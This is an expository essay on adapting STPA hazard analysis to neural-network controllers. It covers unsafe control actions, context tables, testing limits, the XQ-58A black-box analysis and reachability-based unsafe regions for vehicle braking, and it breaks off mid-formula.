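# Identifying unsafe control actions when a learned controller does not follow rules

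## How STPA lists unsafe control actions and where it relies on discrete conditions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably before they build it. Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, look for components that might fail and the events that would follow. STPA instead treats accidents as failures of control. For example, a valve, a pilot and a flight computer may each behave as intended and still together cause a crash. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that computers have made such accidents more important, because software does not wear out. Instead, it does what its developers intended in a system where that behavior is unsafe.

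The usual guide to STPA is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In March 2025, SAE International also published a formal standard for use in any industry, J3307, titled *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It sets the terminology, the steps and the documents an analysis has to produce, and a company can cite it when a contract or a regulator requires a safety assessment. The task force behind the standard worked for five years and drew on more than 47 companies, according to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* by the task force's chair, Vernacchia (2025). Vernacchia's *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (2025) lists Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration and two self-driving car companies, Waymo and Zoox, among the members.

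STPA fits the learned controllers in self-driving cars less well than it fits the controllers in the *Handbook*'s worked examples, which are mostly programs that engineers wrote and people who follow procedures. A learned controller's mapping from inputs to commands comes from training, and no engineer writes it down. How much of STPA still applies depends on where the method assumes that situations and behavior divide into distinct, nameable pieces.

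### The four steps

An STPA analysis begins with the losses that the people responsible for the system want to prevent, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. The analysts then derive hazards from these losses. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard even when the wind carries the gas away from the town. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards.

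In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands (control actions) to a process and receives feedback from it. In STPA, each controller has a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's internal picture of the process, for instance that the aircraft has landed. The control algorithm determines how the controller selects its actions based on the information it has. In a human controller, these are called the mental model and the operating procedure.

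The third step lists the unsafe control actions (UCAs), and the fourth looks for loss scenarios, which explain what could cause a UCA or how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the process. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, illustrates the search for causes with NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The computer shut off the descent engines while the lander was in the air, which was the UCA. It did so because its process model wrongly indicated that the lander was on the ground. The legs had vibrated as they deployed, and the footpad sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown. The sensors, the signal and the software all behaved as specified, but the lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

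### What an unsafe control action contains

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Withholding a command can also be a UCA. Leveson and Thomas write each UCA as a sentence with five parts. In one of their examples, the source is an aircraft's automatic brake controller, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The fifth part is a link to a hazard, here that the aircraft slows down after passing the speed beyond which the crew should no longer abandon the takeoff.

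There are four types:

| Type | Example for the brake controller |
|---|---|
| Not providing the command | No braking during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the automatic brake |
| Providing the command | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking begins too many seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft is down to taxi speed |

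The last type applies only to commands with a duration. If the designers replace one continuous brake command with separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, the same faults appear as timing errors.

Many commands also specify a quantity. The brake controller commands an amount of braking, which can be too little during the landing roll, or greater on one side than the other, which turns the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas classify these cases under "providing" and tell analysts to check for contexts in which the command is never safe, contexts in which too much or too little of it is unsafe, and contexts in which its direction is unsafe. These sub-cases matter a lot for learned controllers, whose output often consists only of quantities.

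The context in a UCA must describe the true state of the system. "Brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a badly written UCA because the belief is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. An analyst can therefore, at least in principle, write the list without knowing how the controller decides. An entry stays on the list even when there is a safeguard. The pilots may have a separate manual brake, but STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts assume the manual brake does not help in time. They then invert each entry into a constraint, such as "the controller must not provide the brake command during a normal takeoff."

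### Thomas's formal version

Left at that, the third step depends on somebody thinking of the right contexts. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, set out to make the search systematic, and a doctoral thesis of the same title, Thomas (2013), developed the procedure further. It expresses a hazardous control action as a tuple of four elements, (S, T, CA, C):

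- S is the controller that can issue the command.
- T is the type, which is either Provided or Not Provided.
- CA is the control action.
- C is the context.

The *Handbook*'s four types are reduced to two here, with timing added later as extra columns in a table. The context, C, is the most detailed part. It is a set of conditions that each pair one variable with one value, such as train motion with "stopped", and no variable may appear twice. The variables come from the hazards. For example, if a hazard involves a person in the doorway, the state of the doorway is a variable. Finally, the event (S, T, CA, C) must cause at least one of the listed hazards.

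Software can handle everything except that last requirement. It forms every combination of the variables' values and pairs each combination with each of the controller's commands and each of the two types. Thomas's example is a train door controller with four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing) and four variables of two values each, which gives 4 × 2 × 2⁴ = 128 candidates. Engineers then strike out the harmless ones. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise because the generated list contains every hazardous control action that the chosen variables can express, so the team only has to remove entries.

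What remains after trimming is a partial specification of the controller. Let HP be true of a command and a context if providing the command in that context causes a hazard, and let HNP be true if not providing it does. Let R be true if the controller is required to give the command in that context. For safety, HP must imply not-R and HNP must imply R. If HP and HNP are both true of the same command and context, no R can meet both requirements, so the design has a conflict that no controller can resolve.

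### The train doors, row by row

The train has three hazards. Doors may close on a person in the doorway; doors may open while the train is moving or away from a platform; and passengers or staff may be unable to get out in an emergency. For the command to open the doors, Thomas gives this context table:

| Row | Train motion | Emergency | Train position | Hazardous if provided at any time? | If too early? | If too late? |
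|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving | No | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Moving | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Stopped | Yes | Doesn't matter | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Stopped | No | Not at platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Stopped | No | At platform | No | No | No |

Row 1 follows directly from the second hazard. A moving train must keep its doors shut wherever it is.

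Row 2 is less clear. If there is a fire on board while the train is moving, opening the doors risks throwing people out, but keeping them closed traps people inside. The "yes" depends on the assumption that passengers can escape into the next car, which the 2012 version of the table states in a note. If they cannot, HP and HNP are both true and the train's design is at fault. The thesis suggests a remedy outside the door controller, which is to stop the train with the brakes so that the dangerous state is short.

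In row 3 the train has stopped and people need to leave, so the controller should open the doors. The timing column is needed here because a late command would still leave passengers in the smoke. In row 4 the train has stopped short of the platform with nothing wrong on board, and passengers could step out onto the track if the doors opened. Row 5 is an ordinary stop, where the command does no harm at any time.

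A second table covers the case in which the controller does not give the command, and it adds the state of the doorway as a fourth variable. Withholding the command is harmless when the train is moving. When the train is stopped in an emergency, withholding the command is hazardous wherever the train is. When the train is stopped at a platform and there is no emergency, withholding the command is hazardous if a person is caught in the doorway. If the doorway is clear, it is only an inconvenience, which is not one of the listed hazards.

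The remaining case is a train stopped away from the platform. In 2012 Thomas gave this case a single row, marked "no" whether or not someone is in the doorway. The thesis splits the row in two. Both rows are still marked "no", but the one with a person in the doorway now has a note recording the assumption that it is better to keep the door closed and alert the crew than to let a trapped passenger fall out. That judgment was already implicit in the 2012 table, but it became visible only when the row was split.

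### What is complete, and relative to what

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of UCA "provably complete", meaning only that no fifth category exists. The claim is plausible. A controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong for the context in itself (which includes having the wrong amount or direction), in its timing, or in its duration. This classification doesn't depend on what is inside the controller, so it covers a neural network as well as a relay.

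There is no such guarantee that the contexts are complete. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values", and adds that the same is true of every other method. The user might list a door's states as "open" and "closed", for example, and forget that it can be partly open. A missing value is fairly easy to fix, since anyone can check whether a list of values covers every possibility. A missing variable is harder to notice, because generating all combinations of the chosen variables does not reveal it. The table above, for example, does not record which side of the train the platform is on, so a command to open the doors on the far side, onto the neighbouring track, falls into row 5 and counts as harmless.

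Adding variables freely is impractical because the number of rows is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Ten variables with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rows for a single command and a single type of unsafe control action. An engineer who judged one row per second without stopping would need 113 days.

Thomas calls the basic procedure a "brute-force" approach and offers several ways to keep tables small. Analysts can choose broader variables, such as "emergency" for anything that requires evacuation, whether fire, smoke or gas. They can also merge rows by entering "doesn't matter", which reduces the second door table from 16 combinations to six rows. Rules can fill many rows at once. In a table for closing the main steam valve of a nuclear power plant, one rule is enough to fill half of the 16 rows: closing the valve while the other cooling systems are inadequate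 may overheat the reactor. Thomas reports filling tables of hundreds of rows from a few such rules. Continuous variables such as speed must be divided into discrete values, and for the train doors only two matter, zero and not zero.

The hazards justify each of these shortcuts. Analysts can merge two rows when the same commands are hazardous in both, even if the controller acts differently in each. When a controller follows a short set of rules, analysts seldom have reason to notice the difference between rows that have the same hazardous commands and rows that produce the same behavior.

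### Learned controllers and rule-like behavior

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the outputs score well by some measure. When the network controls something, engineers call the function from observations to actions its policy. A common way of training a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the controller acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and shifts toward actions that earn more. The aim is the policy

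π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π ],

that is, the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards rₜ over all time steps t, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hazards have no place in the formula of their own. They affect the policy only so far as the designers work them into the reward or add separate constraints.

A policy learns from the situations in its training and how often each one occurs, which together make up the training distribution. The controller may later be used where the situations or their frequencies differ. Engineers call this distributional shift, and it may change the controller's behavior in ways that nobody saw during training.

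*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a learned controller for a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. A single policy, trained over 20 million time steps, controls the drone from takeoff to landing. A conventional design would have separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, and engineers could check each against its own specification.

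A controller's behavior is rule-like if a short list of conditions describes it and the controller acts the same way whenever a given condition holds. For example, a hand-written train door controller is rule-like if it opens the doors whenever the train is stopped at a platform, regardless of the platform or the weather. If a neural network working from camera images replaces that controller, a sunny platform and a wet one at night still belong to the same row of the context table. But they are different inputs to the network, which may open the doors at one and delay opening them at the other. Training may happen to produce rule-like behavior over much of the range of inputs, but it does not guarantee it.

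Some controllers that are not learned also don't follow a short list of rules. An ordinary cruise control, for example, varies its output smoothly with speed. But its equation fits on one line, and an engineer can use it to predict what the controller will do at an untested speed. The equation for a network with many thousands of parameters is of little help in making such predictions.

### Where the method leans on discrete conditions

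STPA relies on discrete conditions most visibly in the values it assigns to variables. Dividing speed into "stopped" and "moving" works for train doors because the hazard changes at zero. The drone has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and may fly at up to 15 metres a second. How close it can get to a tree before it must turn depends on its speed, its heading and the wind together, so no single cutoff for each variable can separate safe from unsafe.

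STPA also needs named commands that somebody designed, such as "open the doors". The drone analysis lists UCAs for a control action called "obstacle avoidance", which is really a phase of the flight. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that a learned policy does not necessarily have individual control actions to list, and suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be the better term. This difficulty shows in one entry, where the drone fails to apply avoidance with enough magnitude to clear obstacles at a safe distance. The entry doesn't specify what magnitude would have been enough in which state, so it comes close to a mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn against, putting the outcome where the context should be.

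A context table gives one answer per row for each command and timing, which is enough for a command like "open". "Brake" during the landing roll is safe at some strengths and hazardous at others, so the *Handbook* writes a separate UCA with a threshold still to be determined. For a controller that sets several quantities many times a second, thresholds would make up most of the analysis. A single row can also cover situations in which the controller behaves differently. If the network brakes properly in one landing and too weakly in another that belongs to the same row, the analyst cannot give one answer for that row about whether the controller commits the UCA.

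The last place where STPA relies on discrete conditions is the search for causes. Thomas now recommends a procedure for this fourth step, which Vernacchia presents as an example of the improvements practitioners should keep up with. In one class of scenario, the controller's input correctly showed the context, but the controller still gave the unsafe command. The analyst asks why it would make that decision. A quick way to find out is to ask experts who know the controller, which took under 15 minutes in one real project. They gave answers like "because it is designed to default to this if that happens". A more rigorous way is to go through a model of the controller part by part, including its responsibilities, process model and control algorithm.

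Both ways require either someone who can read the controller or a design that explains it. Leveson points out that in conventional software the process model may be stored in program variables. An analyst of the Mars Polar Lander could therefore find the variable that indicated touchdown and trace it to the engine cutoff. A network trained end to end may not contain such a variable. Senczyszyn and colleagues found statistical correlations between conditions and unsafe behavior in their drone, but they list the lack of a true causal understanding of the network's decisions as a limitation of their method.

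## Listing hazardous actions without knowing how the controller decides

An analyst who cannot tell why a network gives a command can still work out when that command would be dangerous, because the danger depends on the state of the process, meaning the train, its doors and the people near them. Predicting when the controller will actually give the command requires knowledge of the controller itself. An engineer can often make that prediction for a hand-written program, but may not be able to for a learned controller.

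### Hazardous pairs and the controller's behavior

Let x be the true state of the process and u the command, with "no command" as one of the values that u can take. The answer to the question about the process is then a set of pairs:

H = { (x, u) : giving u in state x leads to a hazard in a worst-case environment }.

For UCAs about timing, x has to include some history, such as the seconds since touchdown. A hazardous row in a context table is a set of these pairs, pairing one command with every state that fits the row's conditions.

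The controller does not receive x itself. It receives an observation, o, which depends on the true state and also on other features, e:

o = g(x, e) and u = π(o),

where g stands for the sensors and π is the policy. The features in e are hazard-irrelevant. They can change the controller's command, but as long as x stays the same they never change which commands are hazardous. Lighting is a typical example. A UCA occurs when

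(x, π(g(x, e))) ∈ H,

which means that the command the controller actually gives in a state is one of the hazardous commands for that state.

In the train example, failing to command the doors to open is hazardous when they have closed on a passenger at a platform. If a network that relies on a camera opens the doors in daylight but not at night, the UCA occurs only at night, even though x is the same in both cases.

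Whether a feature belongs in x or in e depends on the hazard. Rain on the platform changes only what the door controller's camera records. Rain on a runway lengthens an aircraft's stopping distance, so for a brake controller it is part of x. An analyst who is unsure should put the feature in x, because an unnecessary variable only adds rows, while a missing one can hide a hazardous row. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which a car's camera system fails to detect a white vehicle ahead on a snow-covered road. The snow affects both the image and the braking distance, while the white paint affects only the image.

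Keeping H and π separate also helps when the system changes. Retraining the network changes π but not H, so the analysts can keep their list, although they need new evidence about how the controller behaves. Worn brakes change H without any change to the network. H and g alone can sometimes reveal a design fault. If two states produce the same observation and no command is safe in both, any controller that relies on that observation alone will commit a UCA in at least one of them, however well it is trained.

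### Controllers that nobody can read

STPA analysts dealt with opaque controllers long before neural networks, because pilots and operators are controllers too. Leveson and Thomas list the UCAs of a flight crew in the same kind of table as those of the brake computer. One UCA is not powering off that computer when the wheel brakes behave abnormally. Powering it off is also hazardous if the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs their anti-skid function, or if the crew does it too early, before automatic braking has finished. These entries don't include the crew's reasoning. Analysts look for explanations only in the fourth step, for example that the operating procedures did not include powering off the computer after a fault warning.

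This works because the context of a UCA is the true state, not the controller's belief about it. Leveson and Thomas let analysts include previous actions and even controller states, such as whether the automatic brake is armed, but these are also facts about the system.

Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain the method with the X-47B, a drone that lands on aircraft carriers. One unsafe control action (UCA) is that the drone's software aborts the landing when fuel is too low. Another is that the remote operator does not force a landing when fuel is too low. In both cases the context is the fuel in the tank. The analysts consider beliefs when they look for causes. The software has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site and infers a strong one from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude. Its decision rule is to abort immediately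 if the crosswind is too high. The operator has a report that the crosswind is fine and expects the aircraft to land.

An analyst could list both unsafe control actions without knowing that rule, and could still do so if a network replaced the software. The comparison with people is limited, though, because a pilot can explain a decision, however imperfectly, and works from checklists that an analyst can read.

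Some practitioners doubt that this is enough. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025), a slide deck on qualifying learned controllers, states in a heading that STPA is "not sufficient" for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning is end-to-end and it is therefore unclear how to draw the control structure. The objection is fair for the inside of the network, but to write down H, an analyst only needs a boundary where commands leave the controller. Hobbs and colleagues (2022) used STPA to identify UCAs for an aircraft that a neural network flies in formation with a crewed one. Their control structure also includes the ground station and the crewed flight lead, and commands pass between all of these whatever the network does internally.

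### Where the usual procedure stops working

Once engineers have a list of hazardous rows, they would normally test the controller against it, most simply with one test per row. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), in *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), teaches this as equivalence partitioning. The tester divides the inputs into classes that the program should process in the same way. If one value from a class reveals a defect, any other value from that class should reveal it too, so "one test for each partition is sufficient". The ISTQB also warns that understanding how a program will treat different values is often complicated.

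Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, use the term "uniformity hypothesis" for the assumption that all inputs within a range give the same test result. In their example of a car's braking system, the tester divides speed into ranges of 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h. Under the hypothesis, a test at 35 km/h gives the same result as one at 72 km/h.

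For ordinary software, the code often gives some reason to believe that different inputs are handled the same way. If the program compares the speed with 30 and 80 but with no value between them, then 35 and 72 take the same branch. For a network, this reasoning gives no useful equivalence classes. Most inputs run the same code, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, and the parameters determine where the output changes. The white paper calls equivalence classes "extremely difficult to define", for instance when the input is a set of pixels.

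Testers doubted the assumption before anyone applied it to neural networks. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. If a class mixes successes and failures, a passed test is weak evidence about the other members. Dividing the remaining inputs more finely does not help as long as one large mixed class is left. A context table guarantees that all the situations in a row have the same hazards, but the network may still act differently across them.

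Hamlet and Taylor find that a few successful partition tests add little confidence in a program, but they also argue that only partition testing can target rare, catastrophic failures, because a tester can design a class to look for one. The hazardous rows of a context table are classes of this kind. A tester can use them to decide where to look, but one test in each row is not enough.

Cheng and Yan measured how poorly simple classes can fit a network. Their network for adaptive cruise control chooses an acceleration based on the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. They sorted its outputs into five groups, from strong braking to strong acceleration, and started with a single interval for each input. Whenever two test cases in the same class produced outputs from different groups, their program split an interval. After 1,000 tests,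 it had divided the car's own speed into 221 intervals. After 10,000 tests, it had divided that speed into 307 intervals and the distance into 70.

The experiment shows that a table with a few speed ranges would not have predicted what this network does, but it does not show that the network behaves erratically. Cheng and Yan's program always tried to split the car's own speed first, and the order can affect the counts. When they reversed the order of the inputs for a second network, used for lane keeping, the number of intervals for sideways velocity after 1,000 tests dropped from 28 to 1, while other inputs had more. Even a short formula would need many splits if the right acceleration depended on speed and distance together, because rectangular classes fit a slanted boundary badly.

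Wiesbrock and Großmann propose a weaker assumption for learned systems, that every test in a class has the same probability of failing, so the tester has to estimate a failure rate for each class. In their example, checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, takes at least 9,326 tests in a single class, of which up to 513 may fail. They developed the approach for systems such as object detectors and leave reinforcement learning to later work. If a door controller fails more often at night, the tester has to split its row by lighting before even the weaker assumption holds, although lighting has nothing to do with the hazard.

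Controller constraints are also harder to implement. If a conventional brake controller must not brake during a normal takeoff, a programmer can write that condition into the code, but a network has no line of code to change. Wiesbrock and Großmann describe fixing an individual bug as barely possible in a learned system, which leaves retraining, and retraining may change what the network does in other rows. The constraint is still a valid requirement, and engineers can train and test for it or enforce it with a separate filter on the network's commands.

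Not knowing how the controller decides hinders the search for causes most. The *Handbook* gives four general reasons why a controller issues an unsafe command: it has physically failed, another controller has sent it an unsafe input, its process model is wrong, or its control algorithm is inadequate. Analysts can still investigate physical failures and inputs from other controllers, and they can trace bad sensor data as far as the network. Inside the network, they may not be able to tell a wrong process model from an inadequate algorithm, because a network need not store the two separately.

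Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components and found that only two modelled the development process as well as the system's operation. They argue that a failure may come from the training data, the training process or the network's architecture, and that observing failures in operation is not enough to find the cause. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for developing the network and for the layers inside it. They compare it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system, mainly by how much of the system each control structure covers. The comparison shows that DeepSTPA gives analysts more places to look for a cause, but not that they find the right one more often.

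Finally, analysts lose a convenient way of ranking the rows. STPA does not officially rank UCAs by likelihood, but a team with a long list and a limited budget has to choose which rows to examine first. With a hand-written controller, it can put aside a row if no path through the program leads to the unsafe command. A network that has never issued the command may still do so on a new input. The team can still rank rows by how severe the hazard is and how often the process enters the state, because neither depends on how the controller decides.

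### The XQ-58A analysis

Bowers, a US Air Force flight test engineer, and Thomas applied STPA to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, assuming they knew nothing about how its controller would behave. Learned agents first controlled the jet on July 25, 2023, on a three-hour flight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, the agents had developed over millions of hours of simulation, along with flights on another aircraft and ground tests. They were trained with deep reinforcement learning and commanded the roll rate, the throttle and the normal acceleration, which is roughly the g-force a pilot would feel in a turn.

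The aircraft, the agents and the test team each already had safety measures. On the aircraft, command limiters kept each of the agent's commands between a minimum and a maximum, and an auto-disable function switched the agent off if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. The agents had been trained to stay within the limits and could also disable themselves. The test team had abort limits and briefings on what the agent might do wrong, and the remote pilot could disable the agent at any time.

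The STPA came after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments and before the flight. Its three sessions lasted four, five and two days, and the two longer ones included training in the method. Bowers and Thomas focused on the flight test operations rather than the system's internal design. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safety measures around it could handle every situation. In the notation above, they assumed nothing about π, so the agent might issue any command in any state, and something outside it had to prevent each pair in H from causing harm.

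Their control structure shows the agent as a single box. The agent sends flight commands to the aircraft's flight computer, and can also request control or disable itself. The flight computer contains the limiters and the auto-disable function, and it sends back data on the aircraft's state and limits, along with its consent for control. A scripted maneuver levels the aircraft, stabilizes its speed and hands control to the remote pilot. The people in the structure are the remote pilot, an operator for the autonomy software, the pilot of a crewed chase aircraft and a test conductor, who coordinates the others by voice.

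One of the analysis's three main findings was that the command limiters let some unsafe commands through. The limiters checked each command separately, so they could not stop an unsafe combination of commands that were each within their limits. They also kept no record of earlier commands, so the agent could have sent commands that swung back and forth with increasing strength. Fixed limits on each command cannot rule out all of H when the hazard depends on the combination of commands or on earlier ones. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe maneuvers.

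Bowers and Thomas also found that the altitude and airspeed limits of the auto-disable function were hard to change. The testers could not set a stricter limit, fly past it safely and check that the agent switched off. To test the shutoff, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design. The abstract of their conference paper on the analysis appears in a notice by MIT AeroAstro, *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. According to the abstract, the inflexible limits meant that the aircraft needed a new mechanism to keep it within the range of flight conditions approved for the test.

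The remaining finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on without the agent being in control, so a pilot might leave the flying to an agent that was not in control. According to the abstract, such confusion could have catastrophic results, and Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication. The abstract also reports that the scripted maneuver for handing over control, itself a safety measure, introduced new risks.

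### Whether the premise is too strong

If the agent could do anything at any time, every hazardous row still applies, and no amount of training or testing can remove one. Bowers and Thomas use "heavy handed" to describe the extra test procedures that can make up for gaps in the aircraft's own safety mechanisms. Some problems needed makeshift fixes because the design was already settled, so they recommend doing STPA during design. Their complaint is about late changes, which would be a problem under a milder premise too. It doesn't show that this premise requires crude and restrictive safeguards, though it may seem to.

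The premise was also useful. A team that relied on the agents' training might have dismissed commands that swing back and forth as implausible and never asked whether the limiters could stop them. The premise mattered less for the findings about the auto-disable function and the pilot's display, which an analyst could also have made when studying a conventional autopilot. The case is stronger evidence that STPA works at the boundary of an opaque controller than that analysts must assume the worst about what is inside. Bowers and Thomas were also judging their own analysis, and they do not compare it with what another method would have found in the same eleven days. But the earlier assessments had left these gaps open, and nothing in the results suggests that the list of live rows became unmanageable, perhaps because one safeguard often covers many rows.

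A drawback of the premise is that the analysis ignores how good the agent is. The analysis would be the same for a policy with millions of hours of training and for one that picks its commands at random. The test team cannot learn from it whether dangerous oscillations would happen on every flight or never, or how often the remote pilot would have to step in.

The premise also works best when the system has a safe fallback. The XQ-58A had nobody on board, and a remote pilot was ready to take over. A self-driving car in fast traffic cannot safely switch its controller off, because withholding a steering or braking command can be as hazardous as giving the wrong one. Unless the car has a backup that can bring it safely to a stop from any state, its engineers need evidence of what the controller will do in at least some of those states.

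## Describing unsafe actions as regions instead of table rows

Whether a braking command is hazardous in a self-driving car depends on speed and distance together. A context table can only approximate this relationship because each row covers a range of speeds and a range of distances, but an inequality can express it exactly. The state-command pairs that satisfy the inequality form the unsafe region, the continuous counterpart of a table's hazardous rows.

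### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving straight at a fixed obstacle. Its state is the gap to the obstacle, d, in metres, and its speed, v, in metres per second. On a dry road it can brake at up to 8 m/s². The controller sets the braking level every 0.5 seconds and cannot change it in between, so withholding braking now delays it by at least half a second.

If the controller withholds full braking and the car keeps its speed, the car travels 0.5v metres during the delay. Stopping at 8 m/s² then takes another v²/(2 × 8), or v²/16, metres. Withholding full braking is therefore unsafe when

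d < 0.5v + v²/16.

At 10 m/s the limit is 5 + 6.25 = 11.25 m. At 20 m/s it is 10 + 25 = 35 m, about three times as far. An analyst can write the UCA as "the brake controller does not provide braking when the gap is less than 0.5v + v²/16" and link it to the hazard of hitting the obstacle. The context is still the true state of the car, but it is now expressed as a formula.

Suppose a table row covers speeds of 10 to 20 m/s and gaps of 15 to 30 m. The car can wait half a second and still stop at 10 m/s with a 15 m gap, but not at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap. The highest speed at which it can wait that long is 12 m/s for a 15 m gap and about 18.3 m/s for a 30 m gap. The unsafe region covers 47% of the row, so either "yes" or "no" would be wrong for about half of it.

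A finer table helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst divides the row into steps of 1 m/s and 1 m, it becomes 150 rows, and 20 of them still contain both safe and unsafe points. A worst-case analyst has to mark those 20 as hazardous. Smaller steps would shrink the mixed area further but add more rows, and the boundary would always cut through some of them because it is a curve.

Rain enlarges the unsafe region. If the wet road allows only 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the limit becomes 0.5v + v²/8, which is 17.5 m at 10 m/s and 60 m at 20 m/s. The unsafe region then covers about 84% of the same row. Grip therefore belongs in the state x, together with speed and gap. If the car cannot measure grip, a worst-case analyst has to use the wet limit in all weather, and the car will brake much earlier than necessary on dry days.

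The region can also say how much braking is enough. A car that brakes at u m/s² for half a second travels 0.5v − u/8 metres and slows to v − u/2. On a dry road, the command is unsafe when

d < 0.5v − u/8 + (v − u/2)²/16.

At 20 m/s and 30 m, the controller has to brake at 3.8 m/s² or more until its next decision.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

The definition of a UCA requires that the command "leads to" a hazard, but doesn't specify what the controller does next. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road, 45 m from an obstacle, and its controller brakes at 4 m/s². Half a second later the car is moving at 18 m/s with 35.5 m left, and it can still avoid the obstacle because full braking would stop it in 20.25 m. But if the controller tends to hold its braking level, the car needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

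A command is irrecoverable if no later command can prevent the hazard. It is unsafe under this controller if the hazard follows when the controller continues as it usually does. Braking at 4 m/s² from 45 m is unsafe under this controller but not irrecoverable. Every irrecoverable command is also unsafe under this controller, because if no later command can prevent the hazard, the controller's usual ones can't either.

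The same braking level becomes irrecoverable later. After 2.5 seconds the car is moving at 10 m/s with 7.5 m left, and full braking would still stop it in 6.25 m. If the controller brakes at 4 m/s² for another half-second, the car will be moving at 8 m/s with 3 m left, and will need 4 m to stop even with full braking. On a wet road, the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², so at 20 m/s it already can't stop within 45 m.

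In control theory, a set of states is called control-invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of commands keeps the system inside forever. It is called forward-invariant under a given controller if that controller keeps the system inside (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*).

For a worst-case analysis, it is better to define "unsafe" as "irrecoverable". This definition doesn't require predicting what a network will do, and avoiding irrecoverable commands is enough to prevent the hazard. A car that starts in a recoverable state and never receives an irrecoverable command can always still avoid the hazard at the next step. However, the definition doesn't rule out any command until the last moment, when the car is 7.5 m from the obstacle. Avoiding a collision then depends on the full 8 m/s² of braking being available and on something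 applying it.

The alarm would have come 2.5 seconds earlier under the other meaning. But using that meaning requires knowing how the controller will continue to act, which is uncertain for a neural network. A network that held its braking level in every test might brake less the next time. The analysts would also have to redo the list after each round of training.

A compromise is to judge each command by whether one fixed, simple backup could still rescue the system. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses this idea to define a recoverable set. The set contains the states from which the backup avoids failure for a given number of steps and ends in a state where it can keep the system safe. If the car's backup always brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 25 m. This makes the region of unsafe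 commands larger, but engineers can check whether a command is in it by simulating a single known policy.

### The largest set that can be kept safe

The braking example generalizes. Let the failure set contain the states in which the hazard has already happened, and let K be the largest set of states that can be kept safe:

K = { x : some choice of commands avoids the failure set forever, whatever the disturbances }.

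Disturbances are the influences that the controller does not choose, such as wind. The hazardous pairs are then the ones that can leave K:

H = { (x, u) : from x, command u and some disturbance lead to a state outside K }.

For the car on a dry road, K contains every state with d ≥ v²/16. At 20 m/s with a 30 m gap, the car is inside K because it can stop in 25 m. If it coasts for half a second, the gap shrinks to 20 m and the car is outside K.

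Outside K, every command is in H, so no controller can rule out the hazard. The mistake was an earlier command, or a design that allowed the system to start outside K.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a standard way of computing K. It begins with a margin, ℓ(x), which is negative in the failure set and grows with distance from it. For the car, the margin is simply the gap. The method then looks for the value V(x), the smallest margin that will occur on the way if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. In the discrete-time form that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use, each step of the calculation is

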